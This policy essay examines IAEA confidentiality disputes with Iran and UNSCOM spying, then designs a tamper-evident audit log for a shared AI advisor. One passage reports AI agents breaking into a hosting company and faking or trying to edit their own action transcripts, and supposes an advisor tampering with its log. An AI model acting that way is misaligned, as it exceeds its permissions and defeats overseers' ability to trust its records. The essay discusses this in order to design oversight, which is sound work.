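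All this evidence came through Israel, an enemy of Iran. The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers* traces the documents to the archive that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018. Israel chose when to show them to the newspaper. Naftali Bennett, the Israeli prime minister, released the same set soon afterwards, which let other people examine the text but could not establish where it came from. The Institute had earlier compared other papers on Gchine with official Iranian websites and the Agency's reports from the time, and treated them as genuine. The Agency is better placed to test the documents because it can check the supposed Agency papers against its own files.

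On 31 May 2025, the Agency told member states in a report that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, note that these included questions that inspectors intended to ask at upcoming inspections. The Agency did not explain in the report how Iran had obtained the documents. An employee could have handed them over, or someone could have broken into a computer or copied papers from an inspector's luggage.

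Planned questions are among the most damaging things an inspectorate can lose. Suppose inspectors have found uranium particles at a warehouse and want to ask where a certain container went. If the owner knows this a month ahead, he can prepare a delivery note and rehearse the driver. The inspectors will then hear a consistent story and may believe it because it is consistent. A leaked Board report helps a suspect much less, because the Agency has usually asked its questions by then.

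Grossi told a press conference that the matter dated back "a few years". Reporters asked whether the papers were originally Iranian ones that Israel had seized and given to the Agency. According to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*, he answered "No. We received documents from member states", and added that the Agency also had its own assessments. This may mean that some of the papers Iran obtained had come from other governments, in which case Iran might have learned who was informing on it.

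It is unclear whether Grossi and the *Journal* were describing the same papers. "A few years" is an odd way to refer to 2004, and Albright and his colleagues present the finding as new. But they also report that the Agency has a complete copy of the archive that Israel seized. The Agency's conclusive evidence may therefore come partly from the same source as the newspaper's. If so, the two accounts confirm each other less than they seem to.

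Iran called the accusation slander. In its reply of 3 June 2025, it objected that the Agency had presented no "substantiated proof or document" and said the matter would stay on its agenda until the Agency withdrew the claim. Iran did not offer its own explanation for the Agency's evidence.

The complaint about missing proof is fair, even if the accusation is true. The Agency was both the alleged victim of the theft and its investigator, and it asked other governments to accept its finding without seeing the evidence. It may have had to protect a source, but it could have let a few outsiders acceptable to both sides read the papers and say whether the evidence was "conclusive".

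### Staff and former staff

An Agency employee could do more harm than a diplomat because employees can read the files that the reports are based on. But there is much less published evidence of leaks by Agency staff than by governments.

Iran's most specific complaint is about Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards. In the 2021 letter, Iran accused former officials of violating confidentiality, named him as an example and asked for a prompt investigation. It said it had complained repeatedly, most recently on 7 December 2020. But it did not identify in the letter any document or fact that he had disclosed, so an outsider cannot tell whether he did anything wrong.

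The lifelong duty of silence is also harder to apply than Iran suggests. A former official may still explain how centrifuges work, or comment on an Agency report that was written after he left and obtained by a newspaper. Such comments do not breach the duty, even though his experience makes them more useful to readers and more unwelcome to Iran.

Iran also asked the Agency to find out whether former officials could still get into GovAtom. This was a sensible request, because if any of them could, the Agency would have failed to take the basic precaution of closing their accounts.

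An Iranian envoy, Reza Najafi, said that an earlier leak to the Western media confirmed Iran's concern about "the existence of spying at the IAEA", according to Tasnim's *Envoy Regrets IAEA's Failure to Protect Classified Info on Iran's Nuclear Case*. A press leak is weak evidence of spying, because a spy would normally report to an intelligence service and try to keep both his name and the information out of the newspapers.

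The opposite accusation, that staff helped Iran, is no better supported. MEMRI (2022), an organisation that translates Middle Eastern media, relayed a journalist's claim that employees under Director General Mohamed ElBaradei had leaked secret files to Iran in 2004. The journalist posted a picture of what he presented as an Agency document, but it carries the heading of Iran's own Information Ministry, the date 3 May 2004 and a note of 114 attached pages. If it is genuine, it fits the *Journal*'s dates and suggests that the ministry was passing papers to other Iranian officials, but the heading does not show who gave the ministry the papers.

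### Has the Agency broken its own rule?

Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they were "not aware of any instances" in which the Agency had violated its duty under paragraph 5 to protect secrets. Iran alleges two decades of leaks. These claims conflict less than they appear to, because they are mostly about different things.

Paragraph 5 binds only the Agency, but Iran counts every time details of its programme reach people it thinks should not have them, whoever is responsible.

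| What happens | Does Iran object? | Has the Agency broken paragraph 5? |
|---|---|---|
| A diplomat gives a Board report to a reporter | Yes | Only if the Agency distributed the report carelessly |
| The Secretariat gives the Board more detail than it needs | Yes | Yes, but Iran and the Secretariat disagree about what the Board needs |
| The Agency sends reports to members outside the Board | Yes | Arguably, because the paragraph mentions only the Board |
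| The Board releases a report without Iran's consent | Yes | Arguably, on the wording |
| A government leaks intelligence that it also gave the Agency | Mainly to the Agency's use of such intelligence | No |
| Iran obtains the Agency's internal papers | No, it calls the accusation slander | Possibly, if poor security made this easy |
| A former official reveals what he learned at work | Yes | He has broken his own duty, and the Agency has too if it failed to take precautions |

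Iran's legal arguments are strongest where information was disclosed openly rather than leaked. The Agency gives its reports to all members, and the Board votes to publish them. Whatever paragraph 5 says, other governments have accepted this practice for years, and Rosenthal and colleagues evidently did not count it as a violation.

The 2010 statement also needs qualifying in light of later evidence. If the *Journal*'s documents are genuine, Iran was reading confidential Agency reports several years before the statement, and the public learned of it only in 2022. The Agency promised to take precautions and cannot promise that they will always work, so a theft does not prove that it broke its promise. But it does show that an organisation can have a clean record because nobody has discovered the loss.

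### Iran's thirteen proposals

Gharibabadi ended his 2021 letter with 13 proposals, several of which would reduce the number of people who see the reports. Iran wanted the Agency to send the reports only to Board members, mark them "confidential", and stop relying on GovAtom alone to distribute them. It also wanted a secure way of sending reports to the UN Security Council, which it accused of releasing reports on the nuclear deal before the Board had decided to release them.

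Limiting the reports to the Board would probably not stop the leaks. With six accounts for each of the Board's 35 members, about 210 people would still have the reports, and the major powers that argue most about Iran nearly always have seats. The limit would mainly hurt smaller countries, which have few other ways to learn what inspectors found. Closing the accounts of diplomats who have left would take little effort and be hard to object to. The Agency could also give each delegation a copy with slightly different wording, so that a published page would reveal whose copy it was. This would not work if a reporter paraphrased the text, and if it did identify the source, the Agency would have to accuse a member government.

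Iran also asked the Agency to keep detailed inspection results out of its reports and briefings, and to publish nothing about Iran without its consent. Diplomats could not leak details they never received, but the Board would then have to decide whether Iran was breaking its agreement without knowing how much uranium was missing or which plants inspectors could not enter.

Another proposal was for the Agency to brief Iran on how it protects Iranian information and let a delegation see the security arrangements. A state has a legitimate interest in knowing this. But if the Agency's later accusation is correct, Iran had been collecting Agency documents, and a tour could have helped it collect more. The Agency could instead let independent security experts examine the arrangements and tell Iran only whether they were adequate.

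Later reports show that Iran did not get what it wanted on their content and release. In September 2025 the Agency was still marking its reports "For official use only". In June 2026 it reported Iran's stock of enriched uranium to the nearest 100 grams, and the Board published the figure.

The remaining proposals would hold the Agency accountable for how it protects confidential information. Iran wanted regular briefings for the Board and the General Conference, a section on confidentiality in the Agency's annual reports, and a procedure for complaints about current and former staff. It also asked the Agency to consider a Confidentiality Commission that would monitor the protection of information, settle disputes and recommend improvements. Iran modelled this on the OPCW's commission, which has probably never heard a case.

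An IAEA commission could have considered a case in 2025 in which Iran was accused of having confidential Agency documents. Its members could have examined the Agency's evidence in private and reported whether it supported the accusation. They could also have asked how the documents left the Agency, which the Secretariat had an obvious interest in playing down.

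## Has leaked inspection information helped attackers, and what have the accusations done to inspections?

Since at least 2010, Iran has accused the IAEA of helping the people who kill its scientists, sabotage its plants and bomb its nuclear sites. The evidence it has published is thin, but the accusation is not far-fetched, because American intelligence services used an earlier team of weapons inspectors to spy on Iraq.

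### American spying through UNSCOM

Between 1991 and 1998, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA, a separate body, dealt with the nuclear programme. In early 1999, American newspapers disclosed two eavesdropping operations that had used UNSCOM's presence in the country.

UNSCOM's leaders knew about the first operation, code-named Shake the Tree. Inspectors wanted to listen to the Iraqis who were hiding weapons from them, so they secretly brought in commercial scanners that picked up the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces. The United States monitored these messages on and off for nearly three years, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999).

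The Clinton administration confirmed that it had helped at UNSCOM's request. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts of the recordings that concerned weapons and kept the rest (Arms Control Association, *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*). The forces that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam, so the withheld parts were useful to anyone who wanted to attack him. Officials described this as a by-product of the inspections (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

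The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, and the first newspaper reports claimed that the recordings had helped Washington choose targets. American officials conceded to Time that the recordings could provide details on possible targets, but one added, "it helped us only moderately". This admission is the closest thing to a documented case of inspection work helping an attacker, and it is fairly good evidence because the attacker had no reason to invent it.

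Gellman (1999) disclosed the second operation in *The Washington Post*. UNSCOM's cameras eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who installed the system were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in the relay stations to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Aircraft and satellites could rarely pick up these messages because microwaves travel in a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next.

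According to Gellman's sources, the United States kept this from UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, and from his Australian successor, Richard Butler. It wanted a source of intelligence that did not depend on a multinational body. American officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms control inspections but thought they were unlikely to get caught.

Ekeus did not believe the story. He said the relay stations stood outdoors under Iraqi control, and the Iraqi technicians who were always taking them apart would have noticed anything that did not belong. Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan also denied knowing of such an operation (Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not comment on whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors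 Spy On Iraq?*.

The second operation is less certain than the first because the evidence for it comes from anonymous officials and documents the public has not seen. One reason to believe it is that the American government changed its answer. In January 1999, a senior official told reporters that the United States did not put its own agents on UN teams. By March, the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department had all declined to repeat any categorical denial.

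Iran may have noticed the spying before the public did. According to Gellman, an Iranian agent in Baghdad reported to Tehran that the Americans seemed to be eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. Britain intercepted the message and in May 1997 asked the US National Security Agency for an explanation, but did not get one. If the story is true, Iran's suspicion of inspectors is at least partly based on what its own spies saw.

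UNSCOM could not have prevented the second operation by securing its files, because the Americans needed only an excuse to put equipment on Iraqi hilltops, not the files. The members of a shared AI advisor should therefore worry about who builds and repairs the auditors' computers as well as who reads the log.

### Who employed the inspectors?

UNSCOM began without staff, so it borrowed inspectors from governments, which often kept paying them. MacAskill explains in *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'* that this left the inspectors open to the charge that their first loyalty was to their own countries. Scott Ritter, an American who had worked for UNSCOM, wrote that its most sensitive information went to the United States instead of to the commission.

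The IAEA already had an inspectorate, its safeguards department. Hans Blix, who ran the Agency from 1981 to 1997, said the department had 600 people who were "international civil servants" (Aita (2000), in *Blix Takes Over UN Weapons Inspectors for Iraq*). The Agency paid them, and they worked there for years. Such an inspector can still spy for his own government, but he has more to lose, and his government cannot simply order him home with his notes.

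An expert panel chaired by Amorim reported to the Security Council on how to restart inspections in Iraq (Amorim, 1999, *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). The panel wanted the UN to employ more inspectors directly, limit the number paid by their governments and buy its monitoring equipment independently. It also recommended that the relationship with intelligence services be "one-way only", so that inspectors received information but gave none back.

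The one-way rule is sensible but hard to follow completely. The panel accepted that inspectors might have to ask a service to clarify what it had sent. If an inspector asks about one building in a satellite photograph, the service learns which building interests him. The IAEA has the same problem with the intelligence it receives.

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission under Blix. Shortly before starting work in Iraq, it had 270 staff from 44 countries, about three times as many countries as before. Only 27 of them were American, and a quarter had worked for UNSCOM. The UN paid all of them from Iraqi oil sales, although governments had still provided about half of them. Iraq's foreign minister asked Blix to guarantee there would be no spies. According to his spokesman, Blix replied that "we can never guarantee that we have not been infiltrated".

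The inspectors lost their access to Iraq before the disclosures. Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, just before the bombing. But the disclosures badly damaged UNSCOM's chances of returning and gave every government that dislikes inspections an example to cite.

### The killing of Iranian scientists

In late November 2010, a bomb in Tehran killed the nuclear scientist Majid Shahriari, and a separate attack wounded another scientist. Iran's intelligence minister told state television that the IAEA's inspectors included spies and that the Agency must be held responsible (Asharq Al-Awsat). He did not name any. In 2011, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad claimed that the Agency had given Israel the names of Iranian scientists (Radio Zamaneh, *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists*).

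Iran made a more specific complaint that November, after the Agency reported on Iran's suspected weapons work. Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to Director General Amano that the report had made scientists targets for assassination by naming them (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011, *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*). He reserved Iran's right to claim damages. The Jewish Chronicle noted that much of the report had reached Western newspapers before its release on 8 November.

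Amano asked Iran for evidence that the Agency had played a part in the killings. The Tower quotes an Iranian letter whose sender was "stunned" by this request. He enclosed a book on the subject from the Iranian news agency Fars and hoped Amano would read it thoroughly.

A book by a news agency is poor evidence for Iran's accusation, and the 2011 report cannot have helped the people who killed Shahriari a year earlier. The killers could also have found names elsewhere. In 2007, the Security Council published a sanctions list that included Fereydoon Abbasi, the scientist wounded on the day Shahriari was killed. Scientists also publish papers and teach at universities.

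Even so, Soltanieh had a point about the report. The Agency gained very little by printing names while somebody was killing Iranian scientists. If the Board needed to know that one man had run several suspicious projects, the Agency could have called him "official A" and given his name only to governments that had a reason to ask.

Iran has repeated the accusation since the June 2025 war. Its consul general in India, Hassan Mohseni Fard, claimed the Agency's staff had leaked information, including addresses, that let Israel kill 16 scientists (Singh (2025), in *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths*). The model safeguards agreements do not require a state to declare where its scientists live. Inspectors do meet scientists and might learn much about them, but Israel had a much better source in the archive it took from Tehran in 2018, which came from the weapons programme itself.

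### Sabotage

On 8 September 2026, the day before the Board voted on reporting Iran to the Security Council, Iran claimed that confidentiality breaches at the Agency had helped saboteurs attack safeguarded plants (IRNA, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, 2026). The best-known case of sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that briefly stopped Iran's uranium enrichment in November 2010.

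The makers of Stuxnet needed to know how Iran had grouped its centrifuges and which equipment controlled them. Inspectors' files would have helped with the grouping but probably much less with the control equipment, because inspectors check uranium and pipes and have little need to study control software. Iran had also revealed some of the layout itself in 2008, when the president's office published photographs of his visit to the Natanz enrichment plant, some of which showed the screens in the control room.

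Iran wrote to the IAEA about a leaked document and suggested that the Agency might have leaked parts of Iran's first declaration under the Additional Protocol. IAEA officials publicly rejected "any statement implying that the Agency has leaked information" from the declaration. A denial from the accused organisation is weak evidence, and Iran was right to take the possibility seriously because the declaration would have been valuable to a saboteur.

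### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, attacking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran wrote to Grossi on the first day, reproaching him and reminding him that it had repeatedly warned him of Israeli threats (IAEA's *INFCIRC/1301* (2025)). Iranian officials later accused the Agency of giving Israel the locations of nuclear sites.

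The attackers did not need the Agency to find the main sites. An exiled Iranian opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002, before inspectors first visited it. In 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the existence of Fordow only days after Iran told the Agency about it, and said that their intelligence services had been watching it for years. Anyone can now find both sites on commercial satellite images. Israel also killed senior military commanders on the first day of the war, and nuclear inspectors do not keep records of commanders' whereabouts.

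A claim by Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, is a better test of whether leaked inspection information has helped attackers. He said in November 2025 that the first nuclear site Israel hit was a plant in Tehran that made fuel for a research reactor, and that only the IAEA had known about it (Sputnik, *Iranian Official Accuses IAEA of Tipping Israel Off About Nuclear Sites*, 2025).

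If Eslami is right, somebody must have leaked the plant's location, but the leaker need not have worked at the Agency. The Iranians who built, staffed and guarded the plant also knew where it was, and Israeli intelligence had already shown that it could operate in Tehran. An investigator would want to know when Iran told the Agency about the plant, which Agency staff opened the file and whether any report to member states mentioned the plant.

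Inspectors' files could have given the attackers details that satellites cannot show, such as the thickness of a ceiling or which hall held Iran's most enriched uranium. No public evidence shows that the attackers got such details from the Agency, though they may have.

### The documents about Grossi

In June 2025, shortly before the war, Iran announced that its spies had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents. *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, relays what an Iranian intelligence source claimed to Fars: that the documents showed the Agency secretly giving Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of scientists who were later killed.

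The Iranian outlet IranView24 published the first batch on 12 June, the day the Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* describes two of the documents. One is an Israeli request to meet Grossi when he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which countries coordinate their nuclear export rules. The other is an email exchange about a panel discussion between Israel's ambassador to the IAEA, Merav Zafary-Odiz, and somebody called Ali at the University of Washington. IranView24 claimed that Ali represented the IAEA but did not prove it.

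Neither item supports the accusation. Grossi chaired the suppliers' group years before he became Director General in 2019, and meeting ambassadors was part of the chair's job. The JNS article first appeared in an Israeli newspaper, which had its own reasons to dismiss the documents, but a reader can reach the same conclusion from the documents' contents alone. A copy of a confidential Iranian letter with an Israeli file number on it would have been far more damaging, and Iran had good reason to publish its best evidence first.

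Grossi said the stolen material probably concerned Israel's Soreq research centre, which the Agency inspects. If so, Iran may have been holding another country's safeguards information while it complained about the handling of its own.

Iran's accounts of the documents are also hard to reconcile. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*, which covers a televised address by Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, reports Tehran's claim that Israel was spying on the Agency. If it was, Israel did not need Grossi to hand anything over, and Iran's complaint about the Agency's security would be stronger than its complaint about the Director General.

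### Grossi's remarks in March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In March, during the war, Grossi travelled to Washington for a conference and meetings with American officials. He told his audience that Iran's newest enrichment plant was in an underground complex at Isfahan and added that "we haven't visited it yet" (Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*).

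Iran's mission in Vienna protested the next day. It called Grossi's remarks on the location of nuclear materials and facilities "profoundly alarming" and accused him of breaching the safeguards agreement and the Agency's Statute, according to Mehr News, an Iranian outlet. Mehr added that Grossi had mentioned coordinates in recent interviews. He could hardly have given useful coordinates for the new plant, because in November 2026 the Agency still did not know its exact location.

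This dispute was about what the Director General may say openly, unlike Iran's complaints about leaks. Grossi probably told the American and Israeli air forces nothing new, because the Agency had already described the traffic at the Isfahan tunnels in a report that reached the press in February. But he was in the capital of a government that was bombing Iran when he discussed where Iran kept its nuclear material. He could have said that the Agency needed access to all of Iran's enrichment plants without saying where they were, and everyone would have known just as much about whether Iran was complying.

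### How Iran closed its sites

On 2 July 2025, President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Iran gave the Israeli and American attacks as its reason, according to Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025), an opinion article sympathetic to Iran. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since.

Inspections in Iran nearly resumed in June 2026, when Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. A week later, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead and that he was working on the arrangements (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). The broader talks stalled, and the inspections did not take place.

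On 9 September, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association explains that the Board acted because Iran had refused access to the bombed sites and had not given updated reports on its nuclear material. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". When the Board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions, but this time Russia and China can veto any action.

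Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). On 6 November, the US military advertised its reward of up to $20 million. It offered the money and "possible relocation" for information about nuclear "facilities, equipment, and associated personnel", as The Straits Times' *Iran slams US’ ‘repugnant’ $25 million reward for nuclear info* reported. (The headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.)

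Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi and the UN four days later. He asked Grossi to condemn the offer and to prevent anybody from misusing what inspectors had learned (Tehran Times' *Araghchi urges UN, IAEA to condemn US reward offer*). Araghchi's worry about misuse was reasonable. The Americans were probably hoping for an Iranian engineer, but a retired inspector also knows about facilities and equipment, and $20 million is more than he would have earned in his career. His duty of silence is hard to enforce after he retires and might not stop him.

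The Agency promised to protect the information, but the promise did not get its inspectors back in. That same month, Iran told the Agency that inspection talks could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

### Bombs or leaks?

Iran has given several reasons for keeping inspectors out, and most of them have nothing to do with confidentiality.

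| When and where | Iran's reason or condition | About confidentiality? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, law suspending cooperation | The Israeli and American attacks | No |
| September 2026, speech to the Board | The strikes made safe access impossible | No |
| November 2026, letter to the Agency | American threats of further attacks | No, but Iran raised confidentiality in another letter |
| November 2026, joint statement with China and Russia | Attacks and threats must end, with assurances that they will not recur | No |
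| 18 November 2026, mission in Vienna | Attackers could use inspectors' information to choose targets | Yes |
| 29 November 2026, speech by Eslami | The Agency will not condemn the attacks | No |

Eslami said that the suspension was a wartime security measure and had nothing to do with secrecy, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. Iran has also kept admitting inspectors to its power reactor at Bushehr, most recently from 12 to 15 September, days after the Board's vote. If Iran believed that every inspector was a spy, it would presumably have kept them out of Bushehr too, although it risks little by admitting them there because the reactor runs on Russian fuel and holds few secrets.

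Bombing and threats are enough to explain the loss of access. Iran was complaining about leaks as early as 2005 and still let inspectors into its enrichment plants for the next twenty years. It stopped admitting them within weeks of the first air raids. After the June memorandum, it was ready to discuss their return, even though the Agency's confidentiality rules had not changed.

A harsher explanation is that all these reasons are excuses. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a 2 December editorial, says that nothing in the NPT lets a state suspend inspections until the Agency makes a political statement. It argues that Iran is hiding something and that transparency is "the surest protection against attack". The legal point is correct, and Iran may well be hiding something. But regular inspections at Natanz and Fordow until June 2025 did not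 protect either plant from attack.

Iran's fear that inspections could help attackers choose targets is also more reasonable now than it was before the war. The location of Natanz was already well known in 2025, but the attackers now want to know which tunnels survived and where the 440 kg of highly enriched uranium is, and inspectors would find out both. The United States could learn the uranium's location without a leak, because it receives Grossi's regular reports, which are supposed to include that information.

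The Agency could report how much uranium inspectors had found and whether any was missing, but keep the exact location inside the Secretariat until the threat of attack had passed. Governments would still learn whether Iran had diverted the uranium. The United States might object, but it would have trouble explaining why it needed the exact location for verification.

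## How would an auditor-only log of a shared AI advisor work?

People still propose the IAEA as the model for an international AI body, despite its troubles with Iran. Most of these proposals concern the companies and data centres that build AI, not the questions governments ask it. The log described below is therefore new, though it combines the Agency's rules with some existing techniques. Its figures are invented unless a source is named.

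### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. This agency would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. Individual countries would still decide what an AI may say, whereas the members of a shared advisor would have to agree on this. The three did not discuss who would read the audits or what inspectors would have to keep secret.

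Governments took up the idea in September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for an international institution to oversee advanced AI. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The institution could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* lists 22 leaders who endorsed the call, including those of Germany, Canada and South Africa. The leaders of the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, were not on the list, nor were those of Britain and France.

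The leaders want independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks, but the press accounts don't mention a duty to protect what the evaluators learn. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was a little more specific about timing in November, when he asked governments to agree by next year on a framework with "independent, credible oversight" (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). In the reported parts of his speech, he didn't say how the framework would handle secrets either.

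The best argument for an international body concerns countries that build no advanced AI. Britain and the United States already test new models under voluntary agreements with the companies. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. Under the IAEA's model, those countries could receive the conclusions but not the test results, which the companies would be unlikely to give to 191 governments.

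Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have paid more attention to secrecy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent methods that states could use to oversee one another's large-scale AI work confidentially, including security features inside AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programmes. These would help check what a data centre is doing, but somebody would still have to judge whether a particular question broke a rule.

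Miles Brundage, one of the co-authors, now leads AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent AI audits. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises AVERI's founding framework, which defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information. MINT Lab also describes a pilot evaluation in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so the auditor's secrets are protected from the audited company. The IAEA needed similar protection against Iran, which it accuses of collecting the questions its inspectors planned to ask. The auditors of a shared advisor would need it too, because a member that knew their search terms could avoid using them.

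### Building the log

Suppose ten states share the advisor. They set up a governing board with a seat for each state, an operator that runs the computers, and a separate inspecting body that employs the auditors.

Before anyone uses the advisor, the members agree on a written rule about forbidden uses. It might ban help with evading an embargo that they have all accepted, or with planning an attack on another member. The rule will be difficult to word because a government may reasonably ask how its neighbour would invade it, but the answer could also help it plan to invade that neighbour. The members should therefore add a set of decided examples to the rule and update the set as new cases arise. They should also publish the rule, because outsiders who have not read it would learn nothing from a statement that everyone followed it.

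Members can reach the advisor through only one interface. The interface records the member, time, model version, question and answer for every exchange, along with any documents the member attached. Auditors need the model version because one version may refuse a question that the next one answers. The log omits the name of the official who asked, which the member keeps and supplies on request, so a leak would expose fewer people.

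The advisor must have no way to change the log. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) reports that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked steps. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments. They found no case of an agent successfully editing its transcript afterwards, but could not rule it out. An advisor that wanted to please a member, or to hide its own mistakes, might also try to tamper with its log.

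At the end of each day, the operator puts the day's entries into a file and runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint (64 characters with the common function SHA-256). Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The operator publishes the fingerprint, which does not reveal the questions. If somebody later deletes or rewrites an entry, the auditors will get a different fingerprint when they repeat the calculation. Each file also contains the previous day's fingerprint, so nobody can remove a whole day unnoticed.

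A rival might guess the contents of a very short file, calculate the guess's fingerprint and compare it with the real one. The operator can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to every entry. It can also give the member a receipt for each question, which lets the member check that its entry is in the file without seeing anyone else's. Web browsers already rely on public logs built this way to help catch fraudulent website certificates.

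Auditors read the log in the inspecting body's own building, on computers with no outside connection, and leave their notes there. They work in pairs of different nationalities. The computers record who opened each entry, as the OPCW's rules require for secret files on chemical plants. A member can refuse an individual auditor, but the rules should limit how many it can remove at once, because Iran barred several of the IAEA's inspectors together.

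Some AI auditors already follow rules like these. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, lets its researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes this rule and another that lets staff log in to most services only from approved devices. Still, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A log of ten governments' private questions would attract much more capable attackers.

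When an entry looks like a breach, the auditors ask the member about it before they tell anyone else. For example, a question about how smugglers forge the papers for embargoed oil may come from a customs officer who wants to catch them. The member could say which department asked and what it did with the answer. It has a fixed time to reply, perhaps 30 days, and if it refuses, the auditors report that it refused.

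If the reply does not settle the matter, the auditors send a report to the governing board. They name the member and the part of the rule it seems to have broken, and quote as little of the conversation as they can in case the report leaks. The board then decides what to do, with the accused member present but not voting.

Once a year, the inspecting body publishes the total number of conversations, the share that auditors read, the number of queries and how many remain unresolved. It also states whether the auditors found a breach, or that they could not read enough to draw a conclusion. It should not publish the number of questions from each member, because a sudden rise might warn a neighbour that the member's government was preparing for war.

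| Part of the log | IAEA counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule on forbidden uses | The promise not to divert nuclear material to weapons | Auditors must interpret a question, while inspectors can weigh plutonium |
| Interface that records every exchange | The plant's running record of its nuclear material | The operator keeps the log, not the member under inspection |
| Public fingerprint of each batch | Seals | A fingerprint also protects the record from the inspecting body's own staff |
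| Reading on secure premises | Sensitive designs that inspectors study at the state's premises | The record sits with the inspecting body, so the member gives up more control |
| Query to the member | Questions to the state before the Agency draws a conclusion | Almost none |
| Report to the governing board | The Secretariat's reports to the Board of Governors | Every member has a seat on the advisor's board |
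| Public statement | The Safeguards Statement | The auditors also publish how much they read |

### How many conversations must the auditors read?

Suppose the members ask 10,000 questions in a year, 20 of which are forbidden. The auditors read 500 chosen at random and recognise every forbidden question they read. Each forbidden question has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The auditors therefore have about a 64% chance of finding at least one. Reading 1,400 questions would raise that chance to about 95%.

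They will not recognise everything. With *N* questions in the log, *K* of them forbidden, a sample of *n*, and a chance *r* that an auditor recognises a forbidden question on reading it, the formula is approximately:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *r* × *n*/*N*)ᴷ

If auditors recognise only half of the forbidden questions they read, *r* is 0.5. A sample of 1,400 then gives 1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.14)²⁰, or about 77%.

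| Conversations read, out of 10,000 | 20 forbidden, all recognisable | 20 forbidden, auditors recognise half | One forbidden, auditors recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 64% | 40% | 2.5% |
| 1,400 | 95% | 77% | 7% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 96% | 15% |
| 10,000 | Certain | Practically certain | 50% |

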